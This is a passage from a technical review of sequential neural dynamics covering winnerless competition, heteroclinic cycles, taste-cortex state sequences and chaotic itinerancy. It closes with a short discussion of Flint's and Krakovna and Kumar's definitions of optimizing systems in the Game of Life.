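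They also expect a much larger capacity. A Hopfield network of N neurons can store only about 0.14N patterns before errors become common, or about 116 for 830 neurons. *Dynamical Encoding by Networks of Competing Neuron Groups*, which Rabinovich and Laurent's group published in 2001, puts the capacity of a winnerless network at about e(N − 1)!, where e ≈ 2.718. For large N, this is approximately the number of closed sequences that visit some or all of the neurons once each. Ten neurons allow about 1.1 million such sequences of three neurons or more, whereas a Hopfield network of the same size can store only one pattern.

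This comparison overstates the winnerless network's advantage. The Hopfield limit is the number of patterns that one fixed set of connections can hold at once, whereas the factorial counts sequences across all possible sets of couplings, so it applies only if odours can rearrange the inhibition almost at will. If the couplings are fixed and an odour can only select which neurons take part, each group of neurons has at most one order, provided each leader has a single successor. With ten neurons, that leaves at most 968 sequences, one for each group of three or more. This is still far more than the Hopfield limit of one, but far fewer than the million given by the factorial. The factorial also counts two sequences as different messages even if they differ by a single swap, which the neurons that read the output would have to detect despite noise.

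### Learning a sequence in chunks

In the model of odour processing, the modeller has to choose the couplings. *Learning of Chunking Sequences in Cognition and Behavior* (2015), by Fonollosa, Neftci and Rabinovich, describes a network that learns them. They wanted to explain why people remember a long sequence, such as a telephone number, in short segments, or chunks.

The network starts with nearly symmetric inhibition, so the unit with the strongest input wins and stays active. The network then receives a sequence repeatedly. Whenever activity passes from one unit to another, the learning rule weakens the inhibition in that direction and strengthens it in the reverse direction. Once the asymmetry is large enough, the stable states turn into saddles, and the network can run through the sequence without further prompting.

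A second, slower layer learns the chunks in the same way. Each of its units comes to represent a group of consecutive items and selectively inhibits first-layer units so that only the items in its chunk can compete. In one simulation, the network learned a loop of 24 images as three chunks of eight. The recalled sequences have longer pauses between chunks, as they do when people recall sequences. The order is robust if the sequence is not too long.

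Both layers influence each other here, unlike in von der Gracht and Lohse's hierarchical networks, where the lower level does not affect the upper one. The match with human pauses is only modest evidence for the mechanism, because any model that must switch chunks on a slower timescale would pause there too. *Heteroclinic networks for brain dynamics* also discusses binding, the joining of features such as the sight and sound of one object. In that proposal, each sense has its own heteroclinic cycle, and further connections link the cycles.

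### What the locust recordings show

Longer recordings showed that the response reaches a steady state, whereas the 2001 review had compared it to a trajectory with no fixed point. In *Transient Dynamics versus Fixed Points in Odor Representations by Locust Antennal Lobe Projection Neurons* (2005), Mazor and Laurent presented odours for up to ten seconds and followed the firing rates of many projection neurons in 50-millisecond steps. They found three phases: a transient of one to two seconds after the odour begins, a steady state lasting at least eight seconds, and another transient after the odour ends. *A spatiotemporal coding mechanism for background invariant odor recognition* (2013) describes the same phases, with transients of about 1.5 seconds at the onset and 3 seconds at the offset.

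All three phases of the response differ from odour to odour, but Mazor and Laurent could separate the odours best during the transients. The neurons that receive the projection neurons' output also responded least during the steady state. Both findings support the claim that the changing part of the response carries the most useful information. The existence of a steady state counts against the idea that a constant odour keeps the antennal lobe moving round a heteroclinic cycle, since a system on such a cycle would never reach one.

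A simpler explanation is that the odour moves the stable equilibrium, so the activity travels from the old equilibrium to the new one and returns when the odour stops. Buckley and Nowotny (2012) propose such an account as an alternative framework for olfaction in *Transient dynamics between displaced fixed points*. Data from a moth also support this explanation. Shlizerman, Riffell and Kutz (2012), in *Modeling the dynamics of neural codes in the olfaction*, note that repeated presentations of an odour produce a robust trajectory that resembles convergence to a single stable fixed point.

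The two ideas can be combined if the activity passes several saddles on its way to a stable state. *Modelling Odor Decoding in the Antennal Lobe* compares a model with recordings and suggests something close to this. It represents an odour's onset by a short series of metastable states, perhaps only four or five, with activity changing every 50 to 300 milliseconds. Distinguishing this from a smooth curve towards a displaced equilibrium would require showing that the activity slows down at the same intermediate points in each trial. A curved path is not enough, because a network of many neurons can approach even a stable equilibrium by a complicated route.

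### The hunting mollusc

*Clione limacina* is a marine mollusc that cannot see its prey, a smaller mollusc. It usually swims with its head up. Its balance organ, the statocyst, is a hollow sphere lined with 9 to 11 receptor neurons, and a small stone inside presses on whichever receptors lie lowest. After contact with prey, *Clione* swims in tight circles whose plane keeps changing irregularly.

In *Winnerless competition between sensory neurons generates chaos* (2002), Varona, Rabinovich and colleagues proposed that the balance organ itself produces this search pattern. Certain drugs make a nervous system isolated from the body produce similar irregular motor signals, so the irregularity does not depend on feedback from the animal's movements. Recordings from pairs of receptors had also shown inhibitory connections in about 30% of them, and these connections are asymmetric and vary in strength.

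The model has six receptors, one for each direction. Each receptor inhibits two others and is inhibited by two. The researchers had no measured value for each connection, so they chose coupling strengths of 5, 2 and 1.5 to match the general pattern of the recordings. Without prey, the receptor under the stone dominates and the animal can right itself. When prey is present, a hunting neuron excites all six receptors and overrides the stone's effect.

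The model then becomes chaotic. How long each receptor stays active keeps changing, but the active receptors keep the same order. In the dimensionless time of the model, nearby trajectories separate at a rate of 0.016, so a small error doubles about every 43 time units. The motor system would thus receive signals in a predictable order but with unpredictable timing, which could suit an animal that has to search in many directions while coordinating its wings and tail.

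Varona and colleagues attribute the chaos to two weakly coupled loops of three receptors. These loops fit the theory of attracting heteroclinic cycles only loosely. By the May-Leonard criterion, the loop with couplings of 5 attracts strongly. The loop with couplings of 2 has no inhibition in the other direction, so α + β equals 2 and, without the uneven input from the hunting neuron, it lies exactly on the border between attracting and repelling. In the full network, when one receptor is active alone, three others can grow. The theorem of Afraimovich and colleagues requires a single successor, so it does not cover this network.

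Later experiments tested whether the balance organ helps to produce the search. In *Dual sensory-motor function for a molluskan statocyst network* (2004), Levi, Varona and colleagues report that removing *Clione*'s statocysts stopped it from producing the search pattern. In the isolated nervous system, the activity of the statocyst receptors changed along with the search signals even though the preparation was not moving. The same group's *The role of sensory network dynamics in generating a motor program* (2005) adds that electrically stimulating the receptor network can start the search signals, and that removing a few receptors alters those signals substantially.

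These results are strong evidence that the receptors drive the search, a surprising role for a sense organ, but weaker evidence for winnerless competition, because other irregular networks could also drive the muscles. Winnerless competition more specifically predicts that receptors recorded together should activate in a fixed order while their timing varies.

The timing in such models is less free than it looks. Elices and Varona (2025), in *Sequential dynamical invariants in winnnerless competition neural networks*, analysed a chaotic Lotka-Volterra network of this general type. They measured the intervals between the moments when neurons switched on and off, using the most active neuron to mark each cycle. Some intervals varied widely from cycle to cycle but kept a robust relationship to one another. The researchers had earlier found such relationships, which they call dynamical invariants,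 in the circuits that generate rhythmic movements in living animals. A sequence can therefore constrain the proportions of its intervals as well as its order. (Some of the agreement could be trivial if one interval contains another, so the informative cases are intervals that do not overlap.)

### State sequences in the taste cortex

In mammals, the clearest sequences of this kind come from the gustatory cortex, the area of the brain that processes taste. In *Natural stimuli evoke dynamic sequences of states in sensory cortical ensembles* (2007), Jones, Fontanini and colleagues recorded several neurons at once in rats tasting different solutions. Each taste reliably produced its own sequence of states, in which many neurons changed their firing rates together. The switches came at different times in different trials, so averaging over trials would blur them into gradual changes.

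The researchers found the states with a hidden Markov model. This statistical method assumes that the neurons are always in one of a few states, each with its own set of firing rates, and estimates the state at each moment from the recorded spikes. It can find a sequence without using known switch times, but because it assumes discrete states, it would also divide a smooth change into steps. Later studies use safeguards. For example, *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* accepts a state only if its estimated probability exceeds 80% for at least 50 consecutive milliseconds.

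Interfering with the switches provides a better argument that they are real. *Perturbation of amygdala-cortical projections reduces ensemble coherence of palatability coding* uses the field's common description of the response as two states, one that reflects the identity of the taste and a later one that reflects whether the animal likes it. The second state usually begins 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the taste arrives. Soon afterwards, rats that dislike the taste start to gape, a movement that expels it.

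*Impact of precisely-timed inhibition of gustatory cortex on taste behavior* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced the cortex for half a second in the middle of this period. Because the switch comes at a different time in each trial, the silencing sometimes came before it and sometimes after. It affected the gaping only when it came before the switch. A gradual process averaged over many trials would probably not produce such a sharp division.

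Similar sequences occur when animals use taste to make a decision. In *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making*, mice learned to lick the left spout after tasting sucrose or quinine, and the right spout after maltose or a different bitter substance. Each side had one sweet and one bitter taste, so the mice could not rely on sweetness alone. Recordings from four mice again showed the cortex passing through metastable states between the taste and the choice.

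### Whether neurons can follow these equations

The Lotka-Volterra equations let an inhibited neuron's activity get ever closer to zero, which probably doesn't happen in real neurons. In most standard firing-rate models, constant inhibition brings a neuron's activity to a low but fixed level. This stops the network from staying longer and longer near each state, just as spontaneous switching did in Barendregt and Thomas's simulations.

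Chossat and Krupa (2018) explain in *Heteroclinic cycles in Hopfield networks* that the usual firing-rate equations cannot support heteroclinic cycles, because the equations are not smooth where a rate reaches zero or its maximum, which is where the heteroclinic connections would have to lie. Chossat and Krupa therefore smooth the equations with a parameter ε, and a smaller ε keeps them closer to the originals. In one example with three neurons, the network followed a stable heteroclinic cycle when ε was 0.12 and a periodic orbit near an unstable cycle when it was 0.07. At 0.02 it settled at an equilibrium, so the cycle in this example was a product of the smoothing.

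A result from 2026 is more general. Bolelli, Greco and Prandi (2026), in *Modeling sequential cognitive states via population-level cortical dynamics*, study a common model of interacting populations of neurons,

x′ = −x + σ(Wx + b),

where W contains the connection strengths, b the external inputs, and σ is now a smooth curve that limits each population's response. Suppose that one wants the n populations to move among n given activity patterns, each of them an equilibrium. Bolelli and colleagues prove that if these patterns are linearly independent and meet a further positivity condition, W must satisfy detailed balance. This means that, after a suitable weighting of the populations, any two of them influence each other equally. The network then has an energy that can only decrease, which rules out both heteroclinic cycles and repeating orbits. Under some extra assumptions, small changes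 to the connections cannot restore a cycle through these patterns.

They get round this by letting each competitor stand for the combined activity of many populations. In a large enough network, these totals can approximately follow the Lotka-Volterra equations. For three competitors, they give conditions under which the approximation replaces the attracting heteroclinic cycle with an attracting periodic orbit close to it. As an illustration, they trained a network to cycle through three states of a person meditating: sustained attention, mind wandering and awareness of being distracted. They present this as a proof of concept, not as a model of what the brain does during meditation.

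Bolelli and colleagues use the heteroclinic cycle as a template for ordered activity, and name excitable networks, slow manifolds and switching between attractors as other possible mechanisms. This position is more defensible than the early claim that winnerless competition is a general principle of information processing. Because other mechanisms are possible, a reproducible sequence in a recording is not enough to identify the one that produced it.

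### Rival explanations and how to separate them

At least three other mechanisms can produce the same order of states as a chain of saddles.

The states may be true attractors that noise occasionally pushes the system out of. In *Metastable attractors explain the variable timing of stable behavioral action sequences*, Recanatesi and colleagues (2022) trained rats to perform a fixed series of actions at their own pace. Patterns of activity in the rats' secondary motor cortex occurred in a reliable order but with highly variable timing. The researchers reproduced this with a large recurrent network coupled to a smaller feed-forward one. Fluctuations that many neurons share push the network from each attractor to the next, and the coupling gives the transitions a direction. The model predicted a particular structure in the neurons' shared variability, which they then found in their recordings.

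The system may also slow down where an equilibrium used to be. A stable equilibrium and a saddle can merge and vanish when a parameter changes, but motion remains slow in that region, which is called a ghost. The simplest example is x′ = μ + x², which has two equilibria when μ is negative and none when μ is positive. When μ is positive, passing through the ghost takes about π/√μ, which is 31 time units for μ = 0.01 and 63 for μ = 0.0025. In *Ghost Channels and Ghost Cycles Guiding Long Transients in Dynamical Systems*, Daniel Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024) link ghosts into channels and cycles. They argue that these produce more reliable sequences in noisy systems than saddles do.

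In a feed-forward chain, each group of neurons excites the next. No group has to be close to an equilibrium, and the delays between groups determine how fast the sequence runs.

The mechanisms differ in how long the system stays in each state and in how it responds to disturbances:

| Mechanism | Mean stay as noise weakens | Variation between stays | Effect of a brief, weak push |
|---|---|---|---|
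| Saddles | Grows with the logarithm of 1/noise | Moderate; its absolute size barely changes as noise weakens | Can hasten or redirect the next switch, most easily early in the stay |
| Weak attractors | Grows exponentially | About as large as the mean stay | Fades unless it happens to push the system over the barrier |
| Ghosts | Approaches a fixed length | Shrinks as noise weakens | Shortens or lengthens the current stay |
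| Feed-forward chain | Stays close to the transmission delay | Small | Shifts the timing slightly |

The entries assume weak noise and an otherwise constant input. In a real brain the input may also fluctuate, which can make the time any of these systems spends in each state more variable.

Zebra finch song provides unusually direct evidence for a chain. A finch repeats its song very precisely, and some neurons in the brain area that times it fire one short burst at a fixed point in the song. Long, Jin and Fee (2010), in *Support for a synaptic chain model of neuronal sequence generation*, recorded the voltage inside such neurons while the birds sang. The voltage rose sharply 5 to 10 milliseconds before each burst, as expected if the preceding group had just fired. The recordings showed no sign of the slow build-up that a rival class of models predicts.

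A simple chain with fixed delays does not fit activity in the taste cortex, because the switch to the second state can come at any time within about a second. Ghosts with weak noise fail for the same reason, which leaves saddles with fairly strong noise, or weak attractors. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* also found sequences of states in the five seconds before the taste arrived. Rabinovich's original model does not produce these, since its neurons fall silent without a stimulus, whereas noise can move a network among attractors at any time. A heteroclinic network with permanent background input could also produce them, so the finding excludes only one version of winnerless competition.

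The relationships between intervals that Elices and Varona describe could help to decide between the two mechanisms. If independent random events end each stay, the length of one stay should not predict the length of the next. In the May-Leonard model without noise, each stay is a fixed multiple of the one before. A correlation between the lengths of successive stays would therefore favour a mechanism that carries information from one state to the next, provided the experimenter could rule out slow changes in arousal or input that affect several stays at once.

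A more direct test would be brief stimulation at different times during a stay. Near a saddle, a weak push matters most early in the stay, as in the Kirk-Silber example, but in a weak attractor the effect of an early push should fade before the system switches. The half-second silencing in the taste cortex is too long and too strong for this test, because it could delay or prevent a switch that had not yet happened under any of these mechanisms.

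## Chaotic itinerancy

In a chain of saddles, a system moves from one state to the next along fixed connections, while among weak attractors it needs noise to move. In chaotic itinerancy, the system's own chaos breaks up each ordered state and scatters the system before the next one forms. The order of visits can be almost as hard to predict as a series of dice rolls, even when the rules contain no randomness.

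Three researchers independently found this behaviour and published it between 1987 and 1990. Kensuke Ikeda found it in a model of optical turbulence, in which light fed back into a device after a delay and wandered among several modes. Ichiro Tsuda found it in a neural network that recalled one stored memory after another, and Kunihiko Kaneko found it in large sets of coupled chaotic maps. Kaneko and Tsuda (2003) recount in *Chaotic Itinerancy* that the three then jointly proposed it as a general behaviour of systems with many dimensions.

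### One episode

The ordered states are attractor ruins, regions that still draw the system in but no longer hold it. *Toward an interpretation of dynamic neural activity in terms of chaotic dynamical systems* (Tsuda, 2001) explains how they can arise. Suppose a system has several attractors and some change makes them all unstable. If the instability is strong, the system becomes turbulent and no trace of the attractors remains. If it is weak, the system still approaches the places where they used to be but can leave them.

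An episode starts in high-dimensional chaos, with the parts of the system varying almost independently. Eventually the state reaches a region from which it moves quickly to a ruin. Near the ruin many parts move together, so two or three numbers may be enough to describe a system of a hundred parts. This ordered behavior can be a steady state, a regular oscillation or low-dimensional chaos. But at least one direction is unstable, and a small deviation along it grows until the parts no longer move together. The system then wanders chaotically until it is drawn to the same ruin or another one.

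The way out of an attractor ruin is usually narrow, so the system doesn't scatter over the whole state space and may keep some memory of where it has been. In Kaneko and Tsuda's view, this distinguishes chaotic itinerancy from random hopping between attractors.

### Kaneko's coupled maps

The standard example is a set of N identical units, each with a value x(i) that changes in steps:

xₙ₊₁(i) = (1 − ε) f(xₙ(i)) + (ε/N) Σⱼ f(xₙ(j)),  with f(x) = 1 − ax².

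The function f is the logistic map, which is chaotic for many values of a. Each unit's next value is the sum of its own map's output, with weight 1 − ε, and the average over all units, with weight ε. The coupling ε makes the units' values more alike, while the chaos of the map amplifies the differences between them.

A cluster is a group of units with the same value. Units that are exactly equal stay equal, because they follow the same map and receive the same average. If two units differ by a small amount d, the average cancels out of the difference, and the next difference is

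d′ ≈ (1 − ε) f′(x) d = −2a(1 − ε)x d.

For a = 2, the uncoupled map doubles small differences at each step, on average. All the units can therefore stay together only if 2(1 − ε) is below 1, which requires a coupling ε above 0.5. With weaker coupling, a smaller cluster can still stay together if its value is often close to zero, where the map stretches differences very little.

Kaneko distinguishes four phases, which appear in this order as a increases:

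| Phase | Attractors |
|---|---|
| Coherent | All units form one cluster |
| Ordered | A few clusters |
| Partially ordered | Many different groupings coexist, most of them with many clusters |
| Desynchronized | No two units move together |

Itinerancy occurs in the partially ordered phase. Suppose the units have split into two clusters, so that two numbers describe the whole system. Now and then the two values come close together, and the system is briefly at its most ordered, with one number almost enough to describe it. The average then almost equals each unit's own contribution, and both clusters follow the plain map f, which separates neighbouring units faster than the two-cluster motion did. The clusters break up and the system enters high-dimensional chaos, where it is most disordered.

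Simulations of this model have a problem similar to that of vanishing species in the May-Leonard model. Once the values of two units agree to the last digit the computer stores, they can never separate, even if the exact equations would drive them apart. The simulation can then get stuck in a state that the real system would leave.

The behaviour also occurs in physical systems. Kiss and Hudson built an array of coupled electrochemical oscillators and measured how its clusters formed and broke up. According to Kaneko and Tsuda, the results closely resemble those of the coupled maps.

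### Why fragile attractors become common

Kaneko explains the ruins as Milnor attractors in his narrow sense, which draw in many starting states even though arbitrarily small disturbances can dislodge the system from them. As the parameter *a* increases, one attractor after another loses stability. At first, each one stops attracting some of the states right next to it but still attracts states from far away. Near the border between the ordered and partially ordered phases, these fragile attractors sometimes draw in almost all starting states.

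A system would take infinitely long to reach an attractor exactly, so a disturbance can dislodge it while it is still approaching. If it cannot reach any robust attractor from there, it keeps moving among the fragile ones. Kaneko pictures this as a network of arrows, in which there may be an arrow from A to B but none from B to A. He presents it as an idealisation, since real ruins may be slightly more unstable than Milnor attractors. Tsuda (2013) adds in *Chaotic itinerancy* that without any disturbance a system usually converges to a Milnor attractor and stays there. The exception is an attractor with a riddled basin, where every starting state that leads to the attractor has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere.

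Fragile attractors can remain important as noise increases. Weak noise can push the system out of a fragile attractor and into a robust one, from which it never returns. Under somewhat stronger noise, Kaneko often found that the system stayed near the fragile attractor because it was drawn back before it reached a robust one.

Kaneko then asked how many units a system needs before fragile attractors become common. He measured the share of starting states that lead to them, averaged over values of a between 1.55 and 1.72. The share rose as N increased from about 5 to 10 and then levelled off.

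His explanation compares two rates of growth. If each of the N units had its own dividing point, these points would cut the state space into 2ᴺ boxes, and the distance from an attractor to the nearest basin boundary would not depend on N. In the coupled system, each boundary depends on all the units. Since the units are identical, exchanging some of them turns one boundary into another, and the number of boundary pieces grows roughly as (N − 1)!. Five units give 24 pieces and 32 boxes, six give 120 and 64, and ten give 362,880 and 1,024. From about six units on, the boundaries crowd together and become more likely to touch an attractor, which makes the attractor fragile.

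Kaneko first considered a simpler version, in which the attractors themselves crowd together. His simulations contradicted it, because fragile attractors still dominated after most of the other attractors had disappeared. He calls the revised argument rough too, but it does not depend on perfect symmetry. Fragile attractors were also common, though somewhat less so, when the units had different parameters, and another group found them among five or more oscillators that interact by pulses. (Kaneko also suggests a link to the limit of about seven items in human short-term memory. That idea rests on the similar number and a general argument about storing memories as attractors, not on measurements.)

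The estimate of 5 to 10 is for the size at which fragile attractors become prevalent in densely connected systems. It isn't a minimum size for itinerancy, which later studies report in systems of only three units.

### Detection without a definition

Chaotic itinerancy has no agreed strict definition, as Jaworek and Pilarczyk (2026) point out in *Set-Oriented Approach to the Analysis of Chaotic Itinerancy*. For decades, researchers identified it mostly by looking at plots of simulations.

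An early numerical sign of chaotic itinerancy came from Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small differences grow or shrink in each direction. A chaotic system has at least one positive exponent. Estimating the exponents means averaging along a trajectory, and in an itinerant system each visit to an attractor ruin shifts the average. Tsuda reported in a 2013 review that many exponents lie close to zero, some of these never converge, and even the largest can converge extremely slowly. Slow convergence is at most weak evidence of chaotic itinerancy, because some averages along an attracting heteroclinic cycle don't converge either.

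Mierski and Pilarczyk (2025), in *Analysis of the Chaotic Itinerancy Phenomenon Using Entropy and Clustering*, automated the search for chaotic itinerancy in a single trajectory. They used Shannon entropy to measure how widely the values spread within a sliding window of 201 steps. The entropy is low when the values keep returning to a few places. In an itinerant system, it should fall near an attractor ruin and rise during the chaos, so its variance should be high.

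With three logistic maps and a = 2, the variance started to rise as the coupling approached 0.25 and was highest near ε = 0.2574. From ε = 0.2576 the system settled into a stable periodic orbit. The ruins appear at slightly weaker coupling than this ordered state, so they may be closely related to the orbits that are stable after the transition.

For ε = 0.2574, Mierski and Pilarczyk applied an algorithm that finds dense groups of points to 20,000 steps of the trajectory. It found twelve groups in three sets of four. The system cycled through the groups in each set in a fixed order, so Mierski and Pilarczyk counted each set as one ruin. The system spent about 30% of its time outside the ruins. The average stay was between 54 and 74 steps, depending on the ruin, but the median was 8 to 11. Most visits were short and a few were very long, although the algorithm may have counted some brief passages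 as visits.

Three statistical tests then detected no pattern in the order of the visits and no correlation or drift in their lengths. This is weak evidence for chaos, because switching driven by noise would pass the same tests. The tests could also reject real cases of chaotic itinerancy, since Kaneko and Tsuda include systems in which the next ruin depends strongly on the previous one.

A scan over many values of a and the coupling ε found the clearest signs of chaotic itinerancy in a band from about a = 1.6 with almost no coupling to a = 2 with a coupling of about 0.2. This band matches a region in the phase diagram that Kaneko drew by eye in 1990. The worked example, at ε = 0.2574, is not the most typical case, because it lies above the band, near a region where the scan found mostly short jumps between groups and less random sequences.

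Jaworek and Pilarczyk's method examines the whole state space instead of one trajectory. They divided the space into small cubes, followed 250 sample points from each cube for one step, and recorded what share landed in each of the other cubes. These shares are the weights of the arrows in a network of cubes. If the system is itinerant, removing the weak arrows should split the network into several separate regions, which are the ruins.

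Jaworek and Pilarczyk tested this procedure on three coupled maps of a circle, using 216,000 cubes. When they removed arrows with weights below 0.12, a single region remained. A second split off at a threshold of 0.133 and a third at 0.137. The three regions were similar in size, and the entropy of motion inside them was about 30% lower than in the whole system. They conclude that the system is itinerant. With the same procedure, they ruled out itinerancy for two coupled logistic maps with a = 2 at the four couplings they tried. When they scanned the circle maps, they found the strongest signs of itinerancy at couplings of roughly 0.09 to 0.12, with the maps' nonlinearity parameter between 0.5 and 0.55.

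In the circle maps, the system has a 32% to 44% chance of leaving a region at each step, which implies an average stay of only two or three steps. The coarse cubes probably exaggerate this chance, but stays this short hardly fit the usual description of itinerancy, which requires long ones. The method is also limited to systems with few dimensions, because the number of cubes grows exponentially with dimension. With 60 divisions per side, Kaneko's ten-unit system would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ cubes.

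Looser criteria are easier to apply and to meet. *Chaotic Itinerancy in Collective Behaviour Emerging from Active Inference*, a simulation of theatre workshops, counts the behaviour as itinerant because it passes three checks: the states form several clusters, a few stays are much longer than the rest, and nearby trajectories alternately converge and separate. Noise that pushes a system among weak attractors could easily produce the first two.

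### Comparison with a heteroclinic cycle

| | Attracting heteroclinic cycle | Chaotic itinerancy |
|---|---|---|
| Order of visits | Fixed by the connections | Irregular, though some transitions may be more likely than others or impossible |
| Dwell times | Grow from round to round; with noise, they vary around a steady mean | Irregular even without noise |
| Effect of a tiny error | Changes the timing but not the order | Changes the timing and, after some visits, the order |
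| What two runs share | The saddles and their order | The ruins, the possible transitions and, over long runs, how often each occurs |

The long-run statistics may take a very long time to emerge. Tsuda notes in his 2013 review that dwell times follow an exponential distribution in some models and a power law in others. Extremely long dwell times are much more common under a power law, and if they are common enough, the average dwell time never converges, however long the system is observed.

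The two behaviours are also less separate than the table suggests. Kaneko and Tsuda classify itinerant systems by how strongly successive ruins are correlated. The globally coupled maps have very many ruins, and a long chaotic interval can erase almost all memory of the previous ruin. In systems whose units interact only with their neighbours, the paths between ruins are narrower and the next ruin is easier to predict. They place the heteroclinic cycle at the strongly correlated end of this scale, where each path has shrunk to a single line.

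Some models fall between heteroclinic cycles and chaotic itinerancy because their cycles connect chaotic sets instead of equilibria. *Heteroclinic networks for brain dynamics* describes a chaotic heteroclinic network that reproduced switching measured in the roundworm *C. elegans*. A commentary on Tsuda's 2001 review, *Dynamic neural activity as chaotic itinerancy or heteroclinic cycles?* (2002), questions whether itinerancy adds anything to existing research on heteroclinic cycles and on attractors that lose stability in one direction, which it describes as better defined. The criticism about definitions has held up well. But the usual theory of heteroclinic cycles describes connections between known saddles, so it is of little help with a system that has thousands of possible groupings and no fixed paths between them.

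### The evidence from brains

The best-known evidence comes from Walter Freeman's recordings of the olfactory bulb, the first odour-processing centre in a mammal's brain. When an animal smelled an odour it had learned, the activity settled into a regular oscillation specific to that odour. When the odour was new, the activity wandered irregularly among the learned patterns. Freeman read this as an "I don't know" state, which lasts until the animal learns the new odour and forms a pattern for it.

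Tsuda's memory network behaves similarly. It settles on a stored memory if the input is close to one and otherwise wanders among the memories. At each step, a neuron either computes a new output or repeats its last one, at random with a set probability, and special inhibitory cells keep resetting neurons that have become steady. Wandering helps this network learn. Ordinarily, further learning strengthens whichever memory the network is recalling and can destroy the others. Because the wandering network never stays with one memory, Tsuda could store about 50% more memories in it. Transitions caused by added noise alone did not produce this gain.

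The model's similarity to the animal does not show that the wandering in brains is deterministic, because the network would settle on one memory and stay there without its random terms.

Freeman (2003), in *Evidence from human scalp electroencephalograms of global chaotic itinerancy*, later extended the claim to humans using electroencephalograms (EEG), which record electrical activity through the scalp. According to Kaneko and Tsuda's summary, a row of 64 electrodes picked up sudden jumps in the phase of the brain's rhythms. The jumps occurred together over wide areas but not across the midline, and the intervals between them varied chaotically. Kaneko and Tsuda suggest that such jumps may be related to a heteroclinic cycle, and that Freeman's findings could provide a new example of itinerancy if someone verified that the heteroclinic connections exist.

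Ito, Nikolaev and Van Leeuwen (2007), in *Dynamics of spontaneous transitions between global brain states*, recorded transitions between patterns of synchrony in the human alpha rhythm and compared them with artificial series that had the same linear correlations. The real transitions were more predictable. This rules out a linear random process, but a nonlinear system that noise drives from state to state could produce the same result. Ito and colleagues offer itinerancy only as a possible explanation.

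A drug experiment comes closer to showing ruins. Tsuda's 2013 review describes cultured tissue from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. With carbachol present, a drug that imitates a natural transmitter, the tissue switched irregularly among five kinds of activity. Atropine, which blocks the same receptors, stopped the switching and left the tissue in one of the five, depending on where it had started. The same states thus seemed to act as attractors when atropine was present and as passing states when it was not. Noise could still have caused the switching if carbachol only weakened the attractors.

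The neuroscientist Leslie Kay, whose recordings from rats Tsuda cites as evidence, questions part of Tsuda's theory in the commentary *Chaotic itinerancy: Insufficient perceptual evidence* (2002). Kay accepts itinerancy as a useful picture of transitions in the olfactory system, but finds no evidence so far that perception uses Cantor coding. In this further proposal of Tsuda's, a chaotic network drives a stable one, and the stable network's state records the sequence of inputs.

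Tsuda also disagrees with part of Freeman's interpretation. Freeman proposed that the brain's whole set of attractors collapses at each transition and a new set forms. Tsuda argues that, if so, the activity moves from one true attractor to another and there are probably no ruins. He accepts the "I don't know" state as itinerancy, but not every transition Freeman described.

The review *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* lists noise and slow fatigue in neurons or their connections as ways to switch between states. It says that perhaps the most compelling evidence for switching comes from ambiguous images such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. These flips show that a brain can change state under a constant input, but not that chaos causes the change.

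One of Tsuda's simulations suggests a test for chaos. He plotted the network's state at each step against its state at the next. With strongly correlated memories, the points fell on a clear curve, which means that each state largely determined the next. When noise alone caused the transitions, the points formed no curve. An experimenter could look for such a curve in recordings, but failing to find one would not rule out chaos, because chaos in many dimensions also produces a scatter of points with no clear shape.

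### Itinerancy by design

Engineers have tried to use itinerancy to make robots switch between actions without a timetable. Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani (2011), in *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, trained a robot to imitate sequences of actions whose order varied. The fast part of its network learned the individual actions, while chaos in the slow part determined their order.

In *Designing spontaneous behavioral switching via chaotic itinerancy*, Inoue, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2020) used a single network for both actions and their order. They simulated 1,000 randomly connected, chaotic units and another 500 that pass input to them. Each input is one of a few symbols, such as A, B or C, and each symbol is meant to start its own pattern of activity.

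To train the network, the researchers first recorded the chaotic path it happened to follow after each symbol. They then adjusted half of the connections among the chaotic units until the network reproduced that path for one second, regardless of its previous state. Finally, they used a weighted sum of the units' activity to turn each path into a drawing, such as a looping curve. The network as a whole remained chaotic, but nearby trajectories converged for a while after each new symbol, and these periods of convergence serve as the attractor ruins.

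In the second step, the researchers fixed these connections and added a feedback unit that selects the next symbol based on the network's state. They could set the order of the symbols by training only this unit. The network repeated A-B-C with a switch every two seconds, and a version trained on ten symbols went through all ten at half-second intervals. It also learned A-B-C-B, in which the symbol after B depends on the one before it, so the network's state must contain a trace of earlier symbols. In these cases the network no longer showed chaotic itinerancy. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was slightly below zero, and after a small disturbance it returned to its earlier path, as on a limit cycle.

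In the third step, they trained the feedback unit on random sequences. Under one rule, each of the three symbols was equally likely every three seconds; a second rule allowed only some transitions. The trained network was deterministic, but its transition probabilities roughly matched those of each rule, with some errors in timing. The largest exponent was now slightly positive.

The researchers then started ten copies of the network from almost identical states. All ten produced the same symbols for about ten seconds, then began to diverge and ended up with completely different sequences. Each copy still drew the correct curve for every symbol. The patterns and the approximate odds of each transition were therefore reproducible, but the sequence was not.

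The method works only for a limited range of switching intervals. When the interval was too short, small differences had no time to grow, and the sequence became periodic instead of random. When it was too long, training became unstable, probably because the paths had spread so far apart that the feedback unit could no longer detect when to switch.

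## Whether a cycle or an itinerary qualifies as a target

The systems in the earlier sections are reliable in different ways. The May-Leonard model visits its saddles in a fixed order but ever more slowly. Inoue's chaotic network kept roughly to the odds it was trained on, but nearly identical copies soon produced different sequences. Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires only a small target set, a broad basin and recovery from disturbances, so order and pace don't matter. By that standard the May-Leonard cycle is a target, and the system still counts as having reached it even after an extinction permanently ends the sequence.

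### Reaching a state and keeping it

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, the AI safety researchers Krakovna and Kumar (2021) restate Flint's ideas for Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update by the same fixed rule. A property is a set of grid states. A run of the game achieves a property if the grid's state is in the set at some step, and fixes the property if the state stays in the set from some step on.

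Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern robust for a property if it achieves that property in every one of a given range of surroundings. One such pattern, the eater, absorbs gliders, which are small travelling patterns, and ends up alone on the board. They compare the eater to Flint's ball in a valley and a glider to his satellite.

Achieving a property is a weak requirement for anything that repeats. A blinker is a group of three live cells that alternates between a row and a column. On an empty board it achieves both "row" and "column", so it is robust for two mutually exclusive properties.

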